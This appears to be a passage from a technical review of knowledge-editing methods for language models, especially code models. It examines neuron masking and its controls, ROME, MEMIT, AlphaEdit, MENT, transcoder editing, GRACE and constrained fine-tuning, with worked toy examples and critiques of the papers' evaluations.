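Work on other models suggests that the masks contained far fewer neurons than the filter selected. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed increasing numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They tracked its score on a coding benchmark and its perplexity on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across at each step, so lower is better.

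| Share of neurons zeroed at random | Coding score (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.1% | 53.7 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 29.9 | 19.0 |
| 3% | 0 | 142.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 7,910.3 |

These percentages don't carry over directly to CodeGen, because Ji's group also counts the rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Still, the model they tested was useless well before it had lost a tenth of its neurons, while CodeGen kept 94% of its accuracy on other code without its NumPy neurons. Those neurons are therefore very unlikely to have made up a third of CodeGen's feed-forward neurons.

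### The missing comparison with random neurons

Removing any set of neurons does some damage. To measure how much more damage the chosen neurons do, researchers usually mask the same number of random neurons and compare the results. Haider and colleagues report no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 33% loss on NumPy would have occurred with any mask of that size.

The largest random mask that Yin and colleagues tried on Llama 3.1 8B zeroed 12,087 neurons (0.9% of the total). It cut the share of Python problems the model solved from 46.34% to 21.34%, and the share of Go problems from 34.76% to 7.95%. Random masks can also affect languages unevenly. A random set of 2,290 neurons lowered the JavaScript score by 38.8% but the Java score by only 14.8%. If someone had presented these as JavaScript neurons, the result would have looked like a moderately successful edit. The benchmark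 has only 164 problems per language, so chance explains part of the gap, which is a good reason to try more than one random set.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) has a better design, though its subject, detecting cognitive impairment from speech, is far from code. It compares each real mask with 20 random ones matched for the number of neurons in each layer. For the eight masks with the largest effects, it adds a comparison with 20 sets of neurons that fire about as often and as strongly as the masked ones. This second comparison is useful because methods that select neurons by their activation tend to pick unusually active ones, which a random draw mostly misses.

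Switching off a few very active neurons can ruin a model's performance across different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues found 90 neurons, 0.0072% of the total, that were strongly active on all four of their prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a non-English language. Zeroing these neurons reduced all four benchmark scores to zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons left the coding score at 54.5%, slightly above its normal value. CodeGen and PolyCoder kept most of their accuracy on other code, so their masks presumably contained few neurons of this kind. But a mask could also include neurons that are active on most Python code, which might explain some of the side effects.

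The eight rows are still some evidence, because it would be surprising if random masks hurt the target more than other code by a factor of nearly four or more every time. The group's way of selecting neurons also has some independent support. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested two ways of choosing neurons that affect a model's behaviour. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as random ones on most tasks. Neurons whose activation correlated with the relevant tokens did better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Searching triggers for "np." is closer to the second method. But even with that method, the effect came from hundreds of neurons together, and the study found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

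### Testing on the code used for the search

Haider and colleagues took the 10,000 test lines for each target from the same collection of GitHub files in which they had found the triggers, and they describe no separate test set. A neuron enters the NumPy mask because it fired strongly on certain NumPy snippets in that collection. If the same snippets appear in the test, the mask will look more effective than it would on new code. The size of this error is unknown. Using one set of projects to find the neurons and another to test the mask would avoid it.

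*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and tests neurons only on tasks other than the ones used to find them, because masking a task's own neurons would "trivially show an effect" on that task. A similar test for an API could find NumPy neurons using code completion, switch them off, and check whether the model gets worse at explaining NumPy programs.

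The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may also be a poor guide to what the model loses when that neuron is switched off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, zeroed the neurons of an image-recognition network one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. For the average neuron, the 100 images that activated it most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron fired most strongly on snow and skiing but also, at lower levels, on dog-like animals, so its top images alone would not show that removing it affects the network's performance on images of dogs.

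If code models behave similarly, a neuron whose top 50 triggers all involve NumPy could still have most of its effect on code unrelated to NumPy. Leaving out neurons whose top triggers look polysemantic wouldn't exclude this one, so switching it off could still cause side effects.

### Is zero the right value?

Part of the damage may come from the value zero and not from the loss of the neuron's information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* argues that zero lies outside the range of natural activations, so that zeroing can lower performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses three alternatives alongside zeroing:

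- Mean masking sets the neuron to its average activation over other prompts.
- Resampling gives it the activation it has on a different prompt.
- Patching copies the activation from one chosen prompt, such as the same program written without NumPy.

The objection is stronger for some neurons than for others. In the English model that Geva and colleagues examined, at least half of a layer's neurons were inactive on a typical input, so zero was an ordinary value for them. But it is unusual for many neurons to be at zero at once on inputs that normally activate them. For a neuron that is always active, zero is unnatural on every input.

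Setting neurons to their mean activation can be just as damaging as setting them to zero. When Ji and colleagues did this with their 90 always-active neurons, all four scores still fell to zero. The model apparently needs these neurons to vary from token to token, and any constant value removes that variation.

### Masking only part of a neuron's range

Haider later returned to the problem of side effects in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). The paper builds on the observation that a polysemantic neuron often responds to different topics with different strengths. If so, an editor need only silence the neuron when its activation falls in the range typical of the unwanted topic.

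To find this range, the group records the activation on many texts about the topic and computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread. The range is

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If the activations follow a bell curve, the range covers 98.76% of them. The edited model sets an activation to zero when it falls within the range and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

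The CodeGen neuron that fires on both a NumPy call and a web test might, for example, have a mean activation of 4 on NumPy code, with a standard deviation of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The range would then be 3 to 5. If a web test activated the neuron at 7, the neuron would keep working there, whereas ordinary masking would silence it on both. If a web test activated it at 4.5, it would be silenced there too.

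The group tested the method on three text classification tasks: naming the topic of a news story (AG-News), the emotion in a short message (Emotions) and the category of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia). Their "neurons" are individual numbers in the vector that leaves a block (here the next-to-last), not feed-forward neurons. For each class, they selected the numbers with the highest average activation, taking the top 50% in GPT-2, an older model, and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the class they tried to remove and on the remaining classes.

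| Model and dataset | Target class, full masking | Target class, range masking | Other classes, full masking | Other classes, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

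Range masking removed the target class about as well as full masking and did less damage to the other classes in every row. The remaining damage was small in GPT-2 but still severe in Llama, at 48 to 66 points. General language ability held up better, with Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 7.0 to about 8 under range masking, compared with about 12 to 13 under full masking.

Overlapping activation ranges probably explain much of the damage in Llama. On the Emotions data, the ranges overlapped by more than 75% in 41.7% of the comparisons between two classes in Llama, against 25.9% in GPT-2. GPT-2 had also been trained on these classification tasks, while Llama was only given a few examples in its prompt. Such training may well separate the activations for different classes. A code model has not been specifically trained to sort programs by API, so Llama is the better guide to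 what would happen in one.

Milder changes within the range reduced the damage further. In the variant that worked best, the new activation is

0.5 · (|x − μ| / 2.5σ) · x

where x is the original activation. An activation exactly at the mean becomes zero, and one at the edge of the range is halved. For the invented neuron above, 4 becomes 0, 4.5 becomes about 1.1 and 5 becomes 2.5. With this rule, Llama's accuracy on the other DBPedia classes mostly fell by less than 30 points, and its perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6. Replacing all activations of the selected numbers with an average value did worse than zeroing them, raising perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 on the same dataset, where zeroing raised it by 5.2.

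None of these experiments used code. The closest was a test on opening brackets, but its examples, like those for pronouns, punctuation and verb forms, came from Wikipedia text. These tests did use separate examples for finding the ranges (400 per concept) and testing them (100 per concept). Whether NumPy and web tests activate a neuron in a code model at clearly different strengths remains untested.

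Deprecated functions would be particularly hard for either kind of masking. Both torch.svd() and its replacement, torch.linalg.svd(), begin with "torch.", so a filter for that text finds neurons for both calls. A narrower filter could look for the full names, but the two calls appear in similar programs and do nearly the same job. A neuron that supports both may well respond to both with similar strength, in which case no masking range would suppress the old call without also suppressing the new one.

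## How can a stored association be rewritten?

To replace torch.svd() with torch.linalg.svd(), an editor has to change what a layer outputs when the old context appears. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that most later work builds on.

### Writing one association into a layer

A feed-forward layer first computes a coefficient for each neuron and then adds up the neurons' values, weighted by those coefficients. ROME leaves the first step alone and edits the second, which can be written as

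v = Wk

Here k lists the coefficients of all the neurons at one token position, and each column of the matrix W is one neuron's value. Meng and colleagues call k a key and v a value, although both terms now describe the whole layer instead of a single neuron. ROME takes three steps to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. It finds the key k* for the subject. The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, and ROME averages the layer's coefficients at the subject's last token.
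2. It finds a value v* that produces the new answer. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. The optimiser also pays a penalty if the model starts to continue "Space Needle is a" differently. No weights change in this step.
3. It changes W so that k* now leads to v*, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

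The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. C is a matrix that records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the formula by k* reduces the fraction to the first bracket, so W′k* is exactly v*. The change has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector, which here is the first bracket.

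Suppose a layer has two neurons, W and C are both the identity matrix, k* is (1, 1) and v* is (3, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 1) for k*, so the gap is (2, 0). The change is (2, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2, which adds 1 to both entries in the top row of W and makes it [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. The table shows how this change affects other keys, and how the results differ if the first neuron usually fires more strongly, so that C is [[4, 0], [0, 1]].

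| Key | Original output | After the edit, C = identity | After the edit, C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.6, 1) |

With the identity matrix, the key (1, −1) is unaffected because it is at a right angle to k*. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k* and gets half of the change, although nobody asked for it. In general, another key k receives this share of the change:

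share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The last column shows the effect of C. Since the first neuron is more active, ROME puts more of the change on the second one. The output for (1, 0) now moves by only 0.4, but the output for (0, 1) moves by 1.6. The side effects shift towards inputs that are rarer in the sample.

If the layer uses ReLU, coefficients are never negative, so a key like (1, −1) cannot occur. If C is also the identity, two keys have zero overlap only when no neuron is active for both. This hardly ever happens in an ordinary layer, where thousands of neurons are active on a typical input.

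The earlier toy layer with "svd" and "linalg" shows how much this can matter. For the input (2, 1), its key is (2, 1, 0) and its output is (7, 1). Rewriting the value of neuron 1 by hand changed this output to (1, 7), but "svd" still scored higher than "linalg" on the other input, (1, 3), by 7 to 6. ROME with C as the identity also produces (1, 7), but it spreads the change over neurons 1 and 2 in proportion to their activation. The output for (1, 3) then goes from (10, 3) to (4, 9), so "linalg" scores higher there too. In this example, the two keys overlap enough for the second input to receive the full change.

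ROME also causes side effects because of where it reads the key. The key depends on the subject, so anything else the model generates about that subject passes through the edited association. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to change the occupation of the actress Jean Smart to cello teacher in Llama-2. When prompted for her place of birth, the edited model then output a town in the Czech Republic. A code edit whose key came from the token "torch" could similarly disturb PyTorch calls unrelated to the decomposition.

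### Several facts at once, and keys to protect

Whereas ROME inserts one association into one layer, MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many and spreads each over a range of layers. It first computes the vector that the last of these layers should produce for each new fact. It then edits the layers from the bottom up, with each contributing a roughly equal part of the change. Because editing one layer alters the input to the next, MEMIT recalculates the change after each edit. It spreads the change over several layers because smaller changes to the weights tend to be more robust.

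One matrix usually cannot satisfy hundreds of new associations exactly and preserve the old ones as well, so MEMIT settles for a compromise. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the change to a layer as

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of V₁ are the outputs those keys should produce. K₀ holds keys whose outputs should stay the same, typically from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The formula minimises the sum of the squared errors on both sets of keys. In the two-neuron example, with K₀K₀ᵀ as the identity, the edited key gives (2.33, 1) instead of (3, 1), and the key (1, 0) gives (1.67, 0) instead of the (2, 0) it gave after ROME. The edit makes two-thirds of the intended change, and its side effect is two-thirds as large as after ROME. In practice, editors can weight the errors on the K₀ keys to adjust the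 balance between making the edit and preserving other outputs.

*PMET* (2023) changes how MEMIT computes its targets. MEMIT finds a single change to the block's output vector, which combines the outputs of self-attention and the feed-forward layer, and then makes the feed-forward layers produce all of it. PMET jointly optimises a separate change for each part, but uses only the feed-forward change to update the weights. This is meant to avoid writing into the feed-forward layer something that self-attention should contribute. PMET also divides the change among the layers by a square-root rule instead of equally.

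AlphaEdit, the method of Fang and colleagues, gives up the compromise. It restricts the change to directions that the protected keys don't use, known as their null space. To find these directions, it computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues close to zero (up to 0.01 in the paper). From them it builds a projection matrix P and replaces the change Δ with ΔP. Since PK₀ is zero,

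(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's outputs for the protected keys stay as they were. In the two-neuron example, protecting the key (1, 0) means that only the second column of W may change. To reach (3, 1) for the edited key, that column has to absorb the whole edit, and W becomes [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. The key (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), but (0, 1) now gives (2, 1), a larger side effect than ROME's. (AlphaEdit also penalises large changes. In an example this small, the penalty would stop the edit halfway, at (2, 1).)

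The projection P doesn't depend on the new facts, so an editor computes it only once, and applying it takes one extra line of code in MEMIT. For a series of edits, AlphaEdit also adds a term that discourages changes to the outputs of earlier edits.

The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, and it is approximate because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. A sample of Wikipedia facts may poorly represent the keys that arise in Python code. To protect the rest of a code model's knowledge, an editor would presumably have to collect K₀ from code, much as Xue and colleagues did when they estimated C for ROME.

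### One neuron for each wrong token

All these methods change many neurons. Xue and colleagues report that a ROME edit in CodeLlama changes all 11,008 neurons of a layer, and a MEMIT or PMET edit changes 55,040 across five layers. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues present MENT, which usually changes only one neuron for each wrong token.

MENT needs the complete right answer in advance and works through it token by token. For each token the model gets wrong, it does the following:

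1. It scores neurons by how much they contribute to the wrong token, using gradients, and keeps the ten highest.
2. It works out which way to push. For each of the two tokens, it computes a vector that the output matrix would translate into that token, and it subtracts the wrong token's vector from the right one's. For lower layers, it estimates these vectors by interpolating between the model's input and its output.
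3. It simulates the patch on each of the ten neurons and ranks them by expected gain. The first criterion is how far the right token climbs in the model's ranking, and the second is how far the gap in probability narrows.

MENT patches the best neuron first. If the error persists up to a limit of five neurons, MENT undoes the patches and skips it. The patch itself is a weighted average of the neuron's old value v and the rescaled direction s:

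v′ = (v + αs) / (1 + α)

In the toy layer, the direction from "svd" to "linalg" is (−1, 1), which the method rescales to (−0.5, 0.5). With α set to 9 (an invented number), the value of neuron 1 changes from (3, 0) to (−0.15, 0.45). The layer's output for the input (2, 1) becomes (0.7, 1.9), so "linalg" scores higher than "svd" after one patch.

Gu and colleagues tested MENT on CodeGen-2B, StarCoder2-3B and CodeLlama-7B, using three tasks in which the model writes a line of code from an English description. The baseline, adapted from Dai's knowledge neurons, doubles the activation of the neurons it selects. After each edit, the model wrote the same line again from the beginning. The table gives the results for StarCoder2-3B. The measure, called exact match in the paper, is the share of tokens that match the reference, not the share of whole lines.

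| Task | Before editing | Knowledge neurons | MENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python (CoNaLa) | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.935 |
| Assembly code (IA32) | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| Bash commands (TLDR) | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.861 |

MENT beat the baseline on every task in all three models and improved on the unedited model by 0.05 to 0.24. It needed one neuron per corrected token, while the baseline needed roughly two. Each error took 14 to 46 seconds to correct.

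These scores measure only effectiveness, since the group tested each edit on the same line it had used to make the edit. MENT also had access to the reference answer, so the remaining errors are more informative than the scores themselves. The scores stayed below 1 partly because patches interfere with each other. In a Bash command for submitting a job, MENT corrected the command's name, the number of nodes and the file path, but when the model wrote the line again, it replaced a previously correct slash with an underscore.

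To measure generalization and specificity, the group built a benchmark of 450 items. It covers 15 kinds of token, from operators and keywords to API names, with ten pieces of code for each kind and three replacement tokens for each piece. An edit might replace to_json with to_csv, or "return" with "break". The related code for an edit is the other nine pieces of the same kind, where the new token should also become more likely. The unrelated code is 40 pieces of neighbouring kinds, where the new token's probability should not change.

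In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the average distance in rank between the new token and the model's original first choice on related code. The second gives the average number of places the new token moved on unrelated code. Lower is better in both. The rows for random neurons come from a variant that replaces the scores in the first step with random numbers.

| Model | Method | Distance, related code | Movement, unrelated code | Edits skipped |
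|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | Knowledge neurons | 4.60 | 0.00 | 450 |
| CodeGen-2B | MENT | 1.51 | 4.84 | 0 |
| CodeGen-2B | Random neurons | 4.69 | 0.06 | 0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Knowledge neurons | 3.90 | 0.00 | 450 |
| StarCoder2-3B | MENT | 2.40 | 3.44 | 0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Random neurons | 3.92 | 0.02 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Knowledge neurons | 7.08 | 0.00 | 442 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MENT | 2.95 | 2.24 | 0 |
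| CodeLlama-7B | Random neurons | 7.12 | 0.01 | 0 |

The baseline's perfect specificity is meaningless because it skipped nearly every edit, but its rows are useful as a record of the unedited models. Compared with them, MENT brought the new token about 1.5 places closer to the top on related code in StarCoder2-3B, but moved it by 3.4 places on unrelated code. The pattern was the same in CodeGen-2B, with 3.1 places on related code and 4.8 on unrelated code. CodeLlama was the only model in which the token moved further on related code. Part of the larger movement on unrelated code may be an artefact, since a token that starts far down the ranking has more room to move. Even so, the patches seem to promote the new token fairly generally. Gu and colleagues fairly describe MENT as the most balanced of the methods they compared, but none of the others did well on both measures.

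The probabilities are even less favourable to MENT. On related code, the average gap between the probabilities of the new token and the original first choice was slightly larger with MENT than with the baseline in all three models. In StarCoder2-3B, the gap was 0.353 with MENT and 0.302 with the baseline.

This kind of generalization is also of debatable value. The model originally chose the same token for all the related pieces of code, so an edit that replaced to_json with to_csv everywhere would get an excellent score, even though it would break every program that needs JSON. One example in the paper is closer to what a programmer would want. The edit replaced an invented SciPy function for the Manhattan distance, manhattan(), with the real one, cityblock(). Given a context in which a forklift's workload depends on the Manhattan distance, the edited model also used cityblock() for the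 forklift, but it kept its old call for a crane whose workload depends on a different distance.

The most surprising result in the table is that patching random neurons also fixed all 450 errors, with almost no effect on other code, related or not. So a successful patch doesn't require finding the right neurons, though in this experiment the choice of neurons affected how far the edit spread.

### Editing through a transcoder

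Side effects in ROME come from overlap between keys, and ordinary layers have a lot of it because so many neurons are active at once. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced one feed-forward layer of CodeLlama, layer 19, with a transcoder and edited that instead. They call the method TCPE. For an input vector h, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h)

output = W_dec z

This has the same form as the layer it replaces, but training gives it different habits. The loss to minimise is

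loss = ‖original layer's output − transcoder's output‖² + λ · (sum of all activations in z)

The first term trains the transcoder to match the original layer's output. The second penalizes every activation, so the transcoder learns to use few units at a time, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Many units never fire if λ is too large, and many fire on almost every input if it is too small.

The main version has 16,384 units, compared with the 11,008 neurons of the original layer. Training it took 80 million tokens of code from GitHub and about two hours and 20 minutes on one H100 processor. Swapping it in hardly changed how well the model translated Java into D. On average, 117 units (0.7%) were active for one of the group's corrections, compared with about half of the neurons in the original layer.

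TCPE then calculates ROME's update for W_dec but applies it only to the columns of units that are active in k*. This restriction is needed because ROME also changes the columns of inactive units. Suppose two units tend to fire together, so that C is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and k* is (2, 0). Then C⁻¹k* is (2, −2), and ROME adds half of the gap to the first column and subtracts half of it from the second. The change to the second column doesn't affect the output for k*, because the second unit is zero there. But it shifts the output for the key (0, 3), which shares no active unit with k*, by one and a half times the gap in the opposite direction.

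If the editor doesn't change the second column, k* still leads to exactly v*, and (0, 3) keeps its old output. Any input that activates none of the edited units is unaffected. Many inputs meet this condition in a transcoder, but almost none do in an ordinary layer.

ROME subtracts from the second column to protect inputs that activate both units, and the restricted update loses this protection. The key (1, 1) keeps its old output under the full update but receives half of the gap under the restricted one. TCPE therefore depends on the transcoder being sparse enough that such shared activity is rare. The group also tried leaving out weakly active units, such as those with activations of 0.1 or less. The edit then touches fewer columns but falls slightly short of v*.

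One correction concerns the length of a string. In D, str.length is a ulong, an unsigned whole number, which the compiler does not convert to int automatically. The model copied the expression from Java without a conversion, so the group set cast(int)str.length() as the correct answer. The key comes from the end of the Java expression, and the optimiser searches for an output that makes the model write the version with the cast.

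According to the paper's text, 57 units were active for this correction, or 0.35% of the total. One of its tables lists 30 units for this error and 57 for a different one about array syntax, so the numbers were probably mixed up in either the text or the table. Both counts are tiny compared with the size of an ordinary layer.

Xue and colleagues then looked at what activates these units. The ten most active ones responded to tokens such as "str", "string" and "=.length", while ten randomly chosen inactive units responded to tokens such as "if", "N" and semicolons. This makes the edit easier to inspect than one in an ordinary layer. However, the pattern is partly a result of the selection, because the group chose the first ten units for firing on str.length, and such units are likely to fire on similar text.

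The blind rating described earlier, which favoured the transcoder by 33 clear patterns to 4, is better evidence. But a clear pattern can be trivial. The raters accepted a unit that fires on closing brackets and "context-free" units that respond to a single token, such as "th" in the middle of a word.

The group also measured how much eight kinds of translation error overlap in their active units. They divided the number of distinct units active across all eight kinds by the sum of the counts for each kind. This ratio would be 1 if no two kinds shared a unit, and 0.125 if all eight used the same units. The ordinary layer scored 0.16, close to complete overlap. The transcoder scored 0.44, so it separates the errors much better, though they still share many units. When the group corrected the four most common errors together, with the threshold at 0.1, they changed 69 units, only three of which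 were active for all four errors.

On a separate set of Python problems, these corrections left the model's score unchanged, while ROME's lowered it by about two percentage points. This fits the argument about overlap, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that TCPE has practical drawbacks. An editor has to replace part of the model, which requires access to its weights and may subtly change its behaviour. They did not test long series of edits, and they present TCPE more as a tool for understanding how editing works than as a way to update a model on a large scale.

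### Choosing neurons in ordinary layers

Two methods from 2025, both developed for general language models, restrict edits to selected neurons without replacing a layer. FiNE, by Pan and colleagues, scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its value supports the old answer, then adjusts the values of about 20 neurons per fact. In Llama-2-7B, other facts about the same subject survived the edit in 92.6% of tests, compared with 49.1% for ROME, though the edited model's text became somewhat more repetitive. Editing random neurons again worked surprisingly well, installing the new fact in 98.9% of cases and preserving the other facts almost as often (89.4%). As with MENT, the choice of neurons mattered most for generalization. When a question used another name for the subject, the model gave the new answer 89.8% of the time with FiNE's neurons and 73.9% with random ones.

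*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents NMKE, which applies an AlphaEdit-style update only to neurons that help with the prediction. It selects some neurons that contribute across many prompts and some that contribute strongly to at least one, and the spread of their scores determines how many of each it selects. AlphaEdit kept up with NMKE for the first 1,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but after 2,000, NMKE's new facts held in 94% of cases and AlphaEdit's in 32%. Fang and colleagues report about 94% for AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so its breakdown may depend on how the edits are applied. Liu, Sun and colleagues made them one at a time, as a maintainer would probably do when correcting deprecated functions as libraries change.

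## How can an edit leave most of the model untouched?

ROME and its successors rewrite weights that many other inputs also use, so side effects are hard to avoid. An editor can instead store the correction outside the weights, or train the model under strict limits on what may change.

### A memory attached to one layer

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) present a method that changes no weights at all. GRACE attaches a list, called a codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

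- The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake.
- The value is a vector that leads the model to the right answer when it replaces the layer's output.
- The radius is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

GRACE finds the value vector by gradient descent, updating only that vector. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt.

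Suppose the toy layer from earlier has an entry with the key (2, 1), the value (1, 7) and a radius of 1. The input (2.3, 1.4) is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the key, which is within the radius. GRACE discards the layer's own output, (8.3, 1.4), and passes on (1, 7), so "linalg" now scores higher than "svd". The input (1, 3) is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, from the key, which is outside the radius. The layer therefore returns (10, 3), as it did before the edit, whereas ROME changed this output to (4, 9).

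That miss is a good result if the input comes from code unrelated to the decomposition, because GRACE leaves the model's output for that code unchanged. But the principal component analysis function needs the same new call, and if the input comes from there, the model will keep suggesting torch.svd().

When a new edit's radius would overlap an existing entry's, GRACE compares the two answers. If they are the same, it enlarges the existing radius and adds no entry. If they differ, it adds the new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In a test with short factual answers, 1,000 edits needed only 137 entries. In another, where the answers were whole sentences from biographies and hardly any two were alike, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries. Lines of code with different arguments would presumably behave more like the sentences.

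The lookup made a small question-answering model 1.32 times slower, and the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. An editor can inspect the entries and undo an edit by deleting one. The main weakness Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge is that an edit doesn't carry over to facts it implies. If an editor changes the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic doesn't change.

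### Why rewordings fall outside the radius

Li and colleagues tested GRACE on three code models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with the codebook at layer 27 of 32 and an initial radius of 1. In their CoNaLa-Edit dataset, the model writes Python code from a short English request. After editing, the models produced the exact reference code for 80% to 94% of the requests used for the edits. They did so for at most 0.04% of reworded versions of those requests, which is no better than the unedited models.

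To find out why, the group fed CodeLlama each request, a rewording of it, and a similar request that called for different code. They then measured the distances between the last-token vectors, which GRACE uses as keys. The distances from the original requests to their rewordings overlapped heavily with the distances to the requests for different code, so any fixed radius wide enough to include the rewordings would also include many of the other requests. In one example, the request for different code was closer to the original than the rewording was.

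The group deliberately made the test difficult by choosing unrelated requests that were close in meaning to the originals. The position of the codebook may also have affected the result. In Hartvigsen's experiments, edits in the middle layers generalized better than edits in early or late ones, and this codebook was in a late layer, 27 of 32.

Li and colleagues' improved version, A-GRACE, computes the key differently. It averages the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, then passes the average through a small encoder with two layers. Contrastive learning trains this encoder on pairs of requests, with the following loss for each pair:

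loss = y · d² + (1 − y) · max(m − d, 0)²

Here d is the distance between the two encoded requests, and the label y is 1 if one request is a rewording of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The first term pulls rewordings together, and the second pushes unrelated requests apart until their distance reaches the margin m. With a margin of 1.3, an unrelated pair at a distance of 0.8 adds 0.25 to the loss, and one at a distance of 1.5 adds nothing.

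The table gives generalization and specificity as percentages. An output counts toward generalization only if it exactly matches the reference answer, and toward specificity only if it exactly matches the unedited model's output. In the second dataset, CodeSearchNet-Edit, the model describes Python functions in English.

| Dataset and model | Generalization, GRACE | Generalization, A-GRACE | Specificity, GRACE | Specificity, A-GRACE |
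|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa-Edit, CodeLlama | 0.03 | 64.54 | 92.89 | 37.46 |
| CoNaLa-Edit, CodeQwen | 0.04 | 61.42 | 89.07 | 39.55 |
| CoNaLa-Edit, StableCode | 0.02 | 57.78 | 91.69 | 33.06 |
| CodeSearchNet-Edit, CodeLlama | 11.46 | 97.05 | 91.85 | 91.15 |
| CodeSearchNet-Edit, CodeQwen | 19.29 | 93.38 | 86.61 | 86.29 |
| CodeSearchNet-Edit, StableCode | 1.99 | 85.63 | 83.73 | 83.21 |

A-GRACE raised average generalization on CoNaLa-Edit from almost zero to 61.25%. The paper gives this figure as 76.63%, which is the average over both datasets. It also reports no significant losses on other measures, which is true for CodeSearchNet-Edit but not for CoNaLa-Edit, where specificity fell from about 91% to 37%. The new keys must have brought many unrelated requests within the radius along with the rewordings.

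CodeSearchNet-Edit is an easier test of rewording, because its reworded inputs are the same functions with some variables renamed. The margins may also matter, since Li and colleagues used 2.5 for CodeSearchNet-Edit but 1.3 for CoNaLa-Edit. If the radius is 1, a margin of 1.3 means that an unrelated request only slightly closer than intended will trigger the edit.

Both changes to the key were necessary. In CodeLlama, generalization on CoNaLa-Edit stayed near zero when the group averaged the tokens without training an encoder, or trained an encoder on the last token alone. However, Lin and colleagues found that A-GRACE did much worse on different code that needs the same API, probably because its encoder was trained on rewordings and had only learned to match simple ones.

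### Limiting how far or in how many directions the weights move

The most direct way to change a model's answer is fine-tuning, which means training it further on the new answer. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, found that fine-tuning without restrictions taught models new facts but reduced their accuracy on the remaining facts to almost zero.

Ideally, training would stop the loss on all other facts from rising. Checking that is expensive, so Zhu's group limited the weights instead:

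minimise the loss on the new facts, with |θ − θ₀| ≤ δ for every weight

Here θ₀ is a weight's original value and θ its new one. If δ is too small, the model doesn't learn the new fact, and if it is too large, the result is ordinary fine-tuning. FT-L applies this limit to a single feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues enforced it by checking the weights after each training step and resetting any that exceeded the limit to the nearest allowed value. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, so a weight of 0.5 had to stay between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

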